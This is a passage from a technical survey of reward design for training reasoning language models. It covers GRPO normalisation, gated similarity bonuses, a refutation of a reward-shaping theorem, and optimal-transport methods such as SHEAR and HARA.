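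*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's with two Qwen3 models. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, found no significant difference between dividing by the standard deviation of a group, dividing by that of a larger batch, and not dividing. *Many Right Answers* found that dividing by the group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the batch's with a 2-billion-parameter model. None of these experiments used a transport reward. The result with continuous scores is the closest match to one, and it favours not dividing.

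Developers can also round the similarities. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the four values above all become 0.7, so the advantages are all zero. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proves, for a simple model of noise, that coarse scores are better than raw ones for treating nearly equal responses as equal, but somewhat worse for telling different responses apart. Rounding can still magnify a small difference between values on either side of a rounding boundary. Similarities of 0.76, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.74 become 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and if GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, the first rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 for a lead of 0.02. Rounding works better when combined with one of the other remedies.

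Liu and colleagues' GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales them across the batch. It did better than GRPO in most of their tests, and the weight on similarity would keep its effect even in groups with only right answers. But GDPO is risky with a noisy reward because, as *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out, a reward that hardly varies still produces large advantages. If two right answers have similarities of 0.70 and 0.69, two wrong ones have 0.72 and 0.71, and both rewards have equal weight, the combined advantages before rescaling are +0.55 and −0.34 for the right answers and +0.34 and −0.55 for the wrong ones. Differences of a few hundredths in similarity thus make one wrong answer more likely and one right answer less likely. A gate on the similarity reward would prevent this.

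### Does a gated reward leave the best policies unchanged?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use the gated reward

$$r = r_v \left(1 - \alpha + \alpha \,\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_t)\right)$$

where *r*ᵥ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *r*ₜ is a score for the reasoning, and the sigmoid function squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1. They set *α* to 0.2, so a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1. The score comes from a judge trained on pairs of correct traces, but a similarity based on transport could take its place. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.0% after training on correctness alone and 46.0% with the gated reward. On five benchmarks of science and general reasoning, it was 27.9% and 31.1%.

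They also state a theorem that the gated reward has exactly the same optimal policies as correctness alone, but the proof does not hold and the statement is false in general. If it were true, a developer could add any gated bonus without risking accuracy.

The proof relies on potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The developer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every move from *s* to *s*′, where *γ* is the discount factor. For a language model, a state is the problem plus the text so far. Over a whole trace of *T* moves, nearly all of these additions cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the total is

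$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The second term is the same for every policy because every attempt starts from the same problem, but the first term depends on how the trace ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must therefore be zero in every final state, or the best policy can change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly more general condition, that whatever remains at the end must not depend on the actions taken.

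Zhang and colleagues define the potential as the reasoning score when the answer is right, and do not set it to zero at the end. In their derivation, the term that remains is the bonus, which differs between correct traces, so the condition fails. The bonus would be useless otherwise, because with a potential of zero at the end, every rollout for a problem would get the same total bonus, and GRPO would remove it when subtracting the mean. The potential also depends on whether an answer the model hasn't written yet will be right, whereas shaping requires a potential that depends only on the current state.

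A problem with two correct traces is enough to refute the theorem. Suppose their similarities are 0.9 and 0.2, and the gated reward is *c*(1 + 0.5*s*), where *c* is correctness and *s* is similarity. If only correctness is rewarded, each trace gets 1, so any policy that writes only these traces, in any mix, is optimal. Under the gated reward, the first gets 1.45 and the second 1.10, so only the policy that always writes the first is optimal.

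A weaker statement is true of the gated reward: if a model can learn to be right every time, every optimal policy is also always right. The bonus is meant to narrow the choice among accurate policies, but it can also exclude a sound proof that uses a different method from the expert's. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, keeping the potential in final states above zero so that learning is faster.

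### Trading accuracy for closeness

Real models can't be right every time, and then even the weaker statement fails. Imagine a model that can count arrangements reliably by listing them, while the expert uses a neat formula that the model sometimes misapplies. With a gated bonus of half the similarity, the expected rewards are:

| Policy | Accuracy | Similarity when right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
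| Use the expert's formula | 90% | 0.9 | 0.90 × 1.45 = 1.305 |
| List the cases | 95% | 0.2 | 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 |

Using the expert's formula earns more reward than listing the cases, even though it is less accurate and wrong answers earn no bonus. This would remain true until the formula's accuracy fell to about 72%. At the current accuracies, listing the cases earns more only if *w* is below about 0.08.

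The ratio of the lowest to the highest reward for a right answer limits how much accuracy a gated reward can sacrifice. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, this ratio is 0.8, so a policy with less than four fifths of another's accuracy could never receive a higher average reward. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, gives 0.25 for a right answer and up to 0.75 more for matching reference steps, apart from some smaller terms. With those weights, a policy with 45% accuracy and a similarity of 0.9 would receive a higher average reward than one with 95% accuracy and a similarity of 0.2.

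The trade-off doesn't always appear. Zhang and colleagues' bonus raised accuracy, presumably because better reasoning and right answers went together. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on length, the model scored 55.4% on AIME problems before training and 53.3% after GRPO with a gated length reward. Training also cut off answers at 8,000 tokens, which may explain some of the drop. With GDPO and the same gate, accuracy rose to 57.7%.

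A small weight on the bonus limits the trade-off only if normalisation doesn't cancel it. If GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, the weight cancels out in groups with only right answers, and these groups push the model towards the expert just as strongly however small the weight is. A developer who wants the bonus to have little influence therefore needs both a small weight and a different normalisation.

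### ARCHER's looser gate

*ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to solve mathematics problems through labelled actions, such as making a plan or calling a calculator. A program converts worked solutions into reference traces in the same format. One part of the reward, called alignment, measures how many of the reference's actions and operations appear in the model's trace, without using optimal transport.

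The alignment reward applies if the answer is right or the model's tool score is above a threshold. When the reference trace uses the calculator, the tool score gives 0.2 for calling it, up to 0.2 for recording a result for each call, and up to 0.6 for results that match the calculator's output. A rollout with a wrong answer can therefore still earn credit for resembling the reference, so the model can learn from groups of rollouts that would earn no alignment reward if a correct answer were required.

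The total reward gives correctness a weight of 2, the tool score 1, orderly presentation 0.5 and alignment 0.25, with a deduction for excessive length. Even with the loose gate, a wrong answer can earn at most 1.75, while a right one earns at least 2 before the deduction, provided that each score is at most 1. But the tool score checks only whether the arithmetic matches the calculator, so a model that subtracts where it should add still passes if it records the result accurately.

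Dixit and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model. Accuracy was 86.0% with the full reward, 84.1% without the alignment part and 83.0% without gating. Rewarding alignment without gating may therefore be worse than not rewarding it. However, with 1,319 test problems, chance can shift each figure by about a percentage point. Removing the gates may also have changed the tool score, which has its own condition.

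A transport reward could use a similar rule and give credit for closeness to the expert's reasoning when the answer is right or the steps pass an independent check. In mathematics, a calculator or proof checker could do the checking. There is no such check for the clinicians' reasons in the psychosis case.

### When no answer can be checked

If similarity is the only reward, as it could be in fields such as analytical writing, the four rollouts in the first table have advantages of +0.66, −0.44, +1.18 and −1.41. Training then reinforces rollout 3 most strongly, although it is wrong, and makes the correct rollout 2 less likely. The advantages in every group depend entirely on differences in similarity, so noise is a constant problem.

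A language model can act as the gate by judging the answers. *HaPRL* uses a fixed judge to compare each answer with a reference. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what happens when such a judge makes mistakes. The difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \delta_{\mathrm{FP}} - \delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$$

where *δ*_FP is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *δ*_FN is the share of right answers that it rejects. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has *J* = 0.5, so training still favours right answers, with a weaker signal. At *J* = 0 it favours neither, and below zero it favours wrong ones.

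This analysis covers rewards of 0 and 1. A gated bonus makes it more harmful for the judge to accept a wrong answer, because that answer also earns the bonus. If the judge accepted rollout 3, its reward with *w* = 0.5 would be 1.40, the highest in the group.

The developer can multiply similarity by a quality score instead of using a yes-or-no gate, so that a rollout needs both high similarity and high quality to earn a high reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tested this with diversity in place of similarity. Multiplying the two scores gave a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, versus 53.2% for adding them, and the two methods did about equally well on the other tests. The quality score must not be negative, because multiplying a negative score by a higher similarity gives a lower reward.

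Experts in these fields can also disagree about the conclusion. A judge that accepts only the expert's own conclusion would then reward resemblance to the expert, which the reasoning reward already does. A judge that assesses the conclusion on its merits, without seeing the expert's trace, would be a more independent check, though probably less reliable.

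## What has transport distance done in language-model training?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model with the transport reward, which scores the model's reasoning trace by its transport distance from an expert's. Researchers have used transport in other ways in language-model training, and some of their results bear on whether the idea would work, but none of them is evidence for the method.

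The survey by Zhu and colleagues, which covers optimal transport in reinforcement learning up to April 2026, is consistent with this. It lists transport between whole trajectories at scale as an open problem and discusses training on human feedback only briefly. But it leaves out purely applied studies, so a small medical or legal experiment could exist without appearing there.

Of the work that doesn't use transport, *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* comes closest. It trains a model to answer questions about medical images, and part of its GRPO reward compares the embeddings of the model's steps with those of reference steps. The comparison uses dynamic time warping, which doesn't limit how many model steps can match the same reference step. In the psychosis example, time warping therefore scores a trace that mentions the normal copper nine times and the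 flat drug level once above a trace that mentions each fact once, while transport ranks them the other way round. The two measures can train a model in opposite directions, so a good result with one wouldn't show that the other works.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to judge legal reasoning traces. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) rewards a model for matching reference texts, but it turns each text into a single list of features, so optimal transport does not apply.

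*Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) uses a Wasserstein distance as a reward. The model has to mark a region of an image as well as reason about it, and the distance compares the rectangle it marks with the correct one, not the text of its reasoning. The usual score divides the area the two rectangles share by the total area they cover. This is zero whenever they don't overlap, so a near miss scores no better than a rectangle on the far side of the image. The Wasserstein reward treats each rectangle as a Gaussian distribution and keeps rising as the two distributions get closer, even when the rectangles don't overlap. Transport has the same advantage over the KL divergence.

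### Imitating the model's own best sentences

The earliest related method is nested-Wasserstein self-imitation, the 2020 method for which Zhang and colleagues designed their word-level transport reward. The reward is one minus the transport cost between the words of two sentences. Zhang and colleagues state that a transport reward is not effective on its own, because transport between words ignores syntax. This is a problem for the obvious approach of comparing each generated sentence with a human reference and training on the result.

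They therefore use two rewards. The main one can be a standard score such as BLEU, which compares a new sentence with human references. The program stores sentences that do well on this score, and the transport reward measures how close each new sentence is to the stored ones, ignoring any whose main score isn't higher than the new sentence's. The model is imitating its own best past sentences, and the human references affect the transport reward only by determining which sentences are used for comparison.

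The quantity to maximise is

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r(Y)] - \lambda\, W_{\mathrm{nested}}(\pi, B)$$

where *r*(*Y*) is the main score of a sentence *Y*, *π* is the policy, *B* is the store and *λ* sets the strength of the imitation. The distance is nested because it solves two transport problems, one inside the other. Transport between words gives a cost for each pair of sentences. Those costs then serve as ground costs for transport between the model's current set of sentences and the stored set.

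Zhang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, to write sentences rather than chains of reasoning. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods, both for text based on an input such as an image and for text generated without one. The improvements come from the store, the main score and the transport reward together, so it is hard to tell what transport would do alone.

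The second level of the method could be useful when a problem has several expert solutions. Suppose one expert proves a theorem with algebra and another with geometry, and a group of four rollouts has three algebra proofs and one geometry proof. Each rollout has a transport cost of 0.1 to the expert proof that uses the same method and 0.8 to the other. The nearest-expert rule gives all four rollouts a cost of 0.1, so it can't distinguish between them. Nested transport requires each expert proof to receive half of the group's weight, so a third of the algebra rollouts' weight has to go to the geometry proof. If the three algebra rollouts share this equally, each one's average cost rises to 0.33, while the geometry rollout's cost stays at 0.1.

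Training would then favour the rarer method until the group was evenly split. This could stop a model from forgetting one of two good methods, but it would be unhelpful if the model were much better at the more common one.

A year before the nested method, O'Neill and Bollegala (2019), in *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, used transport to test a model instead of training it. They trained a network to caption photographs, using rewards from models of sentence similarity, one of which they had tuned on people's ratings of sentence pairs. When they measured similarity to human captions with the Word Mover's Distance, the network trained with that reward scored 6.97 points higher than one trained on BLEU. So rewarding one measure of meaning also improved another that the network had never trained on. A developer who trains on transport cost would need a separate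 measure to test the model, since a lower transport cost would show only that the training had met its objective.

### Transport as a loss

A reward is a number that a program attaches to finished text. A loss is used more directly to adjust the model. The program calculates how a tiny change to each of the model's parameters would change the loss, then adjusts them all to lower it. This calculation can't pass directly through words the model has picked at random, so a transport loss usually compares quantities inside the model, such as hidden states, which change smoothly with the parameters.

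One use is distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. If the two models split text into different tokens, their predictions don't line up position by position. A transport plan can still match them because it doesn't need sequences of the same length. Researchers have extended transport-based losses from tokens to whole sequences and to the models' internal layers, and have applied them to chain-of-thought text.

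This seems close to learning to reason like an expert, with the teacher as the expert, but a transport reward would score solutions that the model wrote itself. A student that trains on existing worked solutions has the same mismatch between training and use as in supervised fine-tuning.

*ReCAPA* (2026) uses a transport loss to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. The loss is the Sinkhorn divergence between the agent's trajectory and the prompt that describes the task. Minimising it is meant to make the trajectory as a whole fit the task, even if some actions are out of order. The method also corrects the agent step by step, which seems necessary because the robot-arm experiments showed what can happen when a learner skips an early step that later ones depend on. The transport loss doesn't use an expert trajectory, so an agent could closely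 match the description of a task and still have no good way of doing it.

### Finding where right and wrong solutions part

A wrong solution may be sound until its last few lines, but GRPO penalises all of its tokens equally. Chen and colleagues use transport to decide which tokens should count most. Their method is called SHEAR, for Span-level Hidden state Enabled Advantage Reweighting. It compares the right and wrong rollouts within a group, and the Wasserstein distance serves as a weight on the advantage:

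1. Cut every rollout into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, with a new stretch starting every 25 tokens, and record the model's hidden state at each token.
2. For each stretch of a right rollout, find the smallest Wasserstein distance to any stretch of a wrong rollout. Do the same for wrong rollouts against right ones.
3. Divide these distances by the average length of the group's hidden states.
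4. Give each token the largest distance among the stretches that contain it, and multiply its advantage by that number.

The tokens least like anything in rollouts with the opposite outcome therefore get the largest adjustment, which is a penalty in a wrong rollout and a boost in a right one. Step 2 takes the smallest distance because a problem can have several valid solutions, and a stretch shouldn't count as unusual if it resembles any of them. SHEAR thus combines transport inside each stretch with nearest matching between stretches. It doesn't require a rollout to cover everything in another rollout.

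The weights rest on the assumption that distance from the opposing group is related to the quality of the reasoning. To test this, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model attempt each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 eight times. They kept the 83.8% of problems on which it got both right and wrong answers. They then cut each solution off at many points and had the model finish it 16 times from each point. The share of correct completions, called the continuation success, should drop after a bad step.

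They used Spearman's correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises and 0 when there is no such tendency:

| What they compared | Correlation of distance with continuation success |
|---|---|
| Averages over all solutions, by position | −0.96 |
| Changes from one cut to the next within a solution | −0.42 |
| Different solutions cut at similar positions | −0.055 (early) to −0.225 (late) |

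Solution length greatly inflates the first figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that as a solution gets longer, continuation success tends to fall and hidden states tend to drift. Two quantities that both change steadily with length will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated. The last row compares solutions at the same stage, which removes most of this effect, and the correlation there is weak.

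The middle figure, −0.42, is the most persuasive. It covers only the points where continuation success changed by at least one completion in 16. Many of those changes must be due to chance, because when the true success rate is one half, the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of nearly three completions. But such random error normally weakens a correlation, so the figure suggests that the distance responds when a solution goes wrong.

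Chen and colleagues also report that right and wrong rollouts become easier to separate as the distance grows. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen stretch from a right rollout scores higher than one from a wrong rollout, rises from about 0.65 at small distances to above 0.97 at large ones. But the score appears to be continuation success, so the result doesn't show how well the distance itself would identify a wrong rollout.

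### The theory behind SHEAR

Chen and colleagues prove a condition under which the expected distance must rise. They assume that the hidden states of a right and a wrong rollout come from the same distributions up to some point and from different ones afterwards. The measured distance is above zero even before that point, because each stretch of a rollout is a random sample. If *η* is an upper bound on this noise and *D* is the true distance between the later distributions, the expected distance is at most *η* before the point and at least *D* − *η* after it, so it must rise if *D* is greater than 2*η*.

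The difficulty is the size of the noise. Chen and colleagues take

$$\eta = 2\,C M\, n^{-1/d}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in a stretch, *d* is the number of entries in a hidden state, *M* is the greatest length that a hidden state can have, and *C* is a constant. With 100 tokens and 3,000 entries, the last factor is 0.998. Using a hundred tokens instead of one therefore removes almost none of the noise.

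As stated, the condition can't be met at that size. The noise assumption covers any distribution of hidden states no longer than *M*, including points spread evenly over a sphere of that radius. In 3,000 dimensions, nearly all such points are about 1.4*M* apart, so *C* must be about 1.4. The theorem then requires *D* to be more than 5*M*, but distributions inside the sphere can be at most 2*M* apart. Real hidden states are probably far less scattered, so the distance may well rise as Chen and colleagues say. However, the evidence for that comes from their measurements, and the theorem adds little to it.

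### How much SHEAR helps

Chen and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks and three training runs. They also tried two ways of using a trained judge of steps. The table gives percentages, with the better of the two judge methods for each model:

| Model | GRPO | Trained judge | SHEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
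| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 45.4 | 41.2 | 46.9 |

The judge did badly with the largest model. Chen and colleagues think this is because the model drifted away from the kind of text the judge had learned to score. SHEAR takes its signal from the model's current hidden states, so it can't go out of date in this way. A fixed expert trace would also avoid this problem, though a fixed embedding model might still handle the model's new text poorly.

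SHEAR's gains of about 1.5 points are consistent but small. On MATH500 alone, it scored below GRPO with two of the three models. Chen and colleagues also tested each run on the benchmarks every five training steps and reported its best average, which inflates the scores of every method in the table. On programming problems, SHEAR beat GRPO by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

Yu and colleagues later ran SHEAR on three Qwen3 models and found gains over GRPO of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2 points. A simpler method, which weights tokens by how uncertain the model was when it wrote them, did slightly better than SHEAR on all three. Chen and colleagues had found that SHEAR did better on their own models. The advantage of transport over a signal that takes much less compute is therefore in doubt.

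Transport may not be the important part of SHEAR. Chen and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well when they replaced the Wasserstein distance with either the Chamfer distance, which matches each point in either set to the nearest point in the other, or a third way of comparing sets of points. Similarly, in Luo and colleagues' robot experiments, a crude uniform transport plan did almost as well as the best one.

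Averaging the hidden states in each stretch and comparing the averages by cosine similarity was the only method that scored below GRPO, at 48.4% against 48.8%. This 0.4-point gap is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, although Chen and colleagues call it a striking negative result. It is safer to conclude that comparing sets of hidden states works better than comparing their averages, and that how the sets are compared matters much less.

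### Rewarding novelty

Yu and colleagues propose HARA, a method that encourages a model to depart from its usual way of reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of a transport reward's aim. For each problem, HARA uses the tokens' hidden states and positions to compute one barycentre of the correct rollouts and another of the incorrect ones. Each barycentre has 32 points and represents a typical correct or incorrect attempt. HARA then weights the advantage by the distance from the barycentre.

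Among right rollouts, a greater distance means a larger weight, so training reinforces unusual successes most. Among wrong rollouts, a greater distance means a *smaller* weight, so unusual failures get off lightly. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong rollouts, and HARA weights whole rollouts:

| Rollout | Distance from its barycentre | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage with HARA |
|---|---|---|---|
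| Right, typical | 0.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Right, unusual | 0.3 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, typical | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Lighter penalties for unusual failures are meant to keep the model exploring. An unusual approach that fails at first may work after more training, and heavy penalties would stop the model from trying it again.

Yu and colleagues also applied the weights to single tokens, which gave their best results. Average scores over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.4 to 40.2 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 51.4 to 55.1 for one with 4 billion and from 59.1 to 63.9 for one with 8 billion. On three of the benchmarks, the score is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts, so a method that makes attempts more varied has an advantage. The other two use ordinary accuracy, and the gains there were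 smaller but still clear, at 2.2 to 4.0 points.

HARA and SHEAR can treat the same token in opposite ways. An odd step in a wrong rollout is likely to be far from the right rollouts, so SHEAR penalises it heavily. It is also likely to be far from the typical wrong rollout, so HARA penalises it lightly. Both methods improved on GRPO. The meaning of distance in hidden states depends on which rollouts the program uses as the reference, so it's hard to treat distance as a fixed sign of "bad reasoning" or "creative reasoning".

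The choice of distance mattered more in HARA than in SHEAR. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model with weights on single tokens:

| Distance from the barycentre | MATH500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 81.8 | 89.5 |
| Meaning only (Wasserstein) | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Structure only (Gromov-Wasserstein) | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| Both (fused) | 85.2 | 94.0 |

Rewarding meaning alone improved on GRPO by about a point. Rewarding structure alone made the model worse, but rewarding both roughly tripled or quadrupled the gain from meaning alone.

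Since the structural part acts as a position penalty in HARA, this is the best evidence from language models that a transport cost should account for order. But it comes from rollouts by a single model, which probably all reason at a similar pace, while an expert and a model may reason at different paces.

### Keeping a model near its starting point

Transport distance can also replace the usual KL penalty, which penalizes a model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* that KL divergence compares the probabilities of each token separately and ignores which tokens have similar meanings.

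Suppose the earlier copy gives "doctor" a probability of 0.90, and gives "physician" and "banana" 0.05 each. One new policy swaps the probabilities of "doctor" and "physician", and another swaps those of "doctor" and "banana". Both have a KL divergence of 2.46 from the earlier copy. If the ground cost is 0.1 between "doctor" and "physician" and 0.9 between "banana" and either of them, the transport cost is 0.085 for the first policy and 0.765 for the second. A transport penalty would therefore be small when the model switches to a synonym and large when it writes nonsense.

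Na and colleagues call their penalty Wasserstein Policy Regularization. It uses the Sinkhorn algorithm to compare the two models' token probabilities, and derives the penalty for each token from the dual variables of the smoothed transport problem. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would need a table of more than 65 billion pairwise distances, so the method keeps only each token's nearest neighbours and the tokens to which each model assigns the highest probabilities.

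*ENIGMA* (2025) applies a similar restraint to hidden states. It summarises each output as one list of numbers and penalises the Sinkhorn divergence between the current model's summaries and the original model's. Its basic reward is designed to check only whether the output has the right format, not what the reasoning contains.

Both methods measure distance from an earlier version of the model, so they limit how much it changes without giving it a better target. A transport penalty like Na and colleagues' could still be useful alongside a transport reward. If a model starts to write "concentration" where it used to write "level", because the clinicians did, a KL penalty may penalize the change as much as a switch to an unrelated word. The transport penalty would be very small, which would make it easier for the model to adopt both the expert's ideas and the expert's style.

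### From the model's own rollouts to an expert's trace

Computing time looks like a minor obstacle. SHEAR added between 7.4% and 15.5% to the training time of GRPO, and HARA added up to 13.6%, although both compare long lists of hidden states. Comparing a few dozen steps with an expert's should take less time, not counting the time needed to compute the embeddings.

The bigger difference is that SHEAR and HARA compare a model's rollouts with other rollouts by the same model, which share their vocabulary and habits and are roughly as long. Much of the distance between two such rollouts probably reflects what they do differently. An expert's trace also differs from every rollout in style. If that added the same amount to every rollout's transport cost, it would disappear when GRPO subtracts the group's average. But some rollouts will sound more like the expert than others, and the SHEAR and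 HARA results don't show how much of the remaining signal would come from style.

SHEAR and HARA also start from an advantage based on whether the answer is right. They multiply it by weights that are never negative, so they can't turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. They also have no effect when every answer in a group is right, because the advantage is then zero. The published experiments don't cover those groups or fields with no checkable answer, which are the cases where a transport reward is supposed to be most useful.

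HARA's success also raises a doubt about rewarding closeness to an expert. At first, such a reward may also encourage novelty, since an expert's method can be one that the model rarely tries. Once the model has learned that method, a transport reward would keep pushing every rollout towards the same trace. If much of HARA's gain comes from variety, this could make a model better on its first attempt but less likely to solve a hard problem at least once in sixteen attempts. A developer would have to measure both success rates to know whether this happens.

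## Do other comparisons with expert reasoning work as well?

Researchers have trained language models on several rewards for reasoning like an expert that don't use optimal transport. Some of these rewards compare meanings, some compare the kinds of steps in two traces or the gradients the traces produce, and one uses a trained judge. In comparisons on the same problems, they usually raised scores by one to six points over a reward for correct answers. These results help show which features of a comparison matter, but not whether transport would do better, because nobody appears to have tested a transport reward alongside the others.

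### One similarity score for a whole explanation

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Tutors had written a step-by-step explanation for each question, and GRPO rewarded the model for an explanation with a similar meaning. An embedding model turns each explanation, however long, into a single list of numbers. If *g* is the embedding of the model's explanation, *t* is the tutor's, and *r* is the average of a random sample from the dataset, the reward is

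$$4\,[\cos(g,t) - \cos(g,r)]$$

All explanations of exam questions have fairly similar embeddings, and the second term removes the similarity that any of them would have. A vague explanation close to the average therefore gets very little reward. The program adds separate rewards for the right answer, the right format and a thinking block that isn't empty.

Because of the subtraction, copying the tutor exactly doesn't earn the highest possible reward. Suppose the tutor's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the average embedding. An exact copy would earn 1, while an embedding that points in the direction from the average to the tutor's would earn about 2.8, although its similarity to the tutor's is only 0.35. Real explanations may never produce such an embedding, but the reward still pushes the model past the tutor's embedding in that direction. Arase and colleagues' correction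 avoids this problem by subtracting the average from both embeddings before comparing them.

Three language models then judged pairs of explanations, and Pappone and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players:

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 1554 |
| Similarity of meaning plus shared words | 1542 |
| Shared words (ROUGE) | 1507 |
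| Score from a language-model judge | 1481 |
| Baseline model | 1467 |

A lead of 47 points, like the first row's over the third, means winning about 57% of comparisons. Rewarding similar meaning produced explanations that the judges liked better, but the answers were hardly more accurate than with the cruder rewards. On a set of reasoning questions, the model scored 58.1% with the reward for meaning and 58.0% with either the reward for shared words or the one from the judge, compared with 46.5% for the baseline model. The experiment had no version that rewarded correctness but not the explanation, so it can't show how much of the rise from 46.5% came from resembling the tutors.

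With one score for the whole text, a developer can't tell which of the tutor's points the model left out. In the SHEAR experiments, comparing averages was the only variant that scored below GRPO, which is another reason to compare sets of points.

### The best match for each expert sentence

Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, split the text into sentences first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether a scan is appropriate for a patient with a given condition. The American College of Radiology publishes guidelines in which panels of specialists rate each scan and justify the rating. A larger Llama model condensed the justifications into short factual claims, with people checking for errors. The reward for the reasoning, which they call the joint reward, is

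$$R = c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(e_i, m_j)$$

where *c* is 1 if the rating is right and 0 otherwise, *e*ᵢ is the embedding of the expert's *i*-th claim, and *m*ⱼ is the embedding of the model's *j*-th sentence. In words, each expert claim takes its best match in the model's text, and the program averages the similarities.

Apart from the correctness gate, this equals one minus the transport cost in the extreme case of the loosened constraints described earlier. The model still has to cover everything the expert wrote, but it isn't penalized for extra sentences, even false ones.

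The measure of success was macro F1, which scores the model's precision and completeness on each of the three ratings and gives the ratings equal weight. The equal weighting matters because about 64% of the cases are rated "usually not appropriate".

| Training | Macro F1 | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, no medical papers to read | 33.5 | 1.0 |
| Correctness reward, with papers | 45.6 | 1.2 |
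| Papers, plus a language model's score for the reasoning | 52.7 | 1.8 |
| Papers and the joint reward | 51.6 | 1.3 |

Tziakouri and Menolascina report an improvement of 18 points over the baseline in the first row, but two thirds of it came from giving the model the papers that the specialists had cited. The second row is the fair comparison, and the reasoning reward improved on it by 6 points. This is still a good result, and the difference was statistically significant in a test on the individual answers. The language-model judge, which also compared the reasoning with the specialists', did about equally well but took longer. On four conditions absent from training, the gain over correctness alone was 4 points.

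Tziakouri and Menolascina note that the specialists' justifications are mostly unordered facts, so a reward that ignores order loses little information.

### Comparing steps in order

In other tasks, a later step depends on an earlier one. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, trained small models to answer questions about charts. The model has to name the type of chart, copy the data into a table and then derive the answer in steps. A program can check the chart type and the table against the truth. For the derivation, the program compares the model's steps *w* with the steps *w*\* of a reference derivation:

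$$R = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} s(w_i, w^*_i) + s(w_{\text{rest}}, w^*_{\text{rest}})$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each of the model's first three steps has to match the reference step in the same position, and everything after the third step counts as one block of text.

Sinha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that can read images, with and without this part of the reward. All the other rewards, including the one for the right answer, stayed in place:

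| Benchmark | Without derivation reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| PlotQA | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| ChartFC | 63.9 | 77.6 |
| EvoChart | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| ChartQAPro | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| ChartBench | 65.3 | 68.3 |

The gains are mostly between 1 and 3 points. The gain is larger on ChartFC, a set of yes-or-no questions, but most of it recovers points lost in training with the other rewards. The original model scored 74.4 there when it answered directly. With two other models, the derivation reward added between 0.2 and 8.9 points on the three harder benchmarks.

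The method also avoids magnifying small differences in reward. Sinha and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation only when it is greater than 1, so rollouts with nearly equal rewards keep small advantages.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *RLKD*, are stricter about order. Their references are traces by DeepSeek R1. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrites each trace as a series of steps, and each step has a plan, a sub-problem and an answer to the sub-problem. Another copy of the same base model judges whether two texts match. The program then goes through the two series together:

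1. If the plans for a step match, the step earns 1 point.
2. If the sub-problems don't match, the program halves the step's points.
3. If the answers don't match, the program halves them again.
4. At the first step where the plans don't match, scoring stops.

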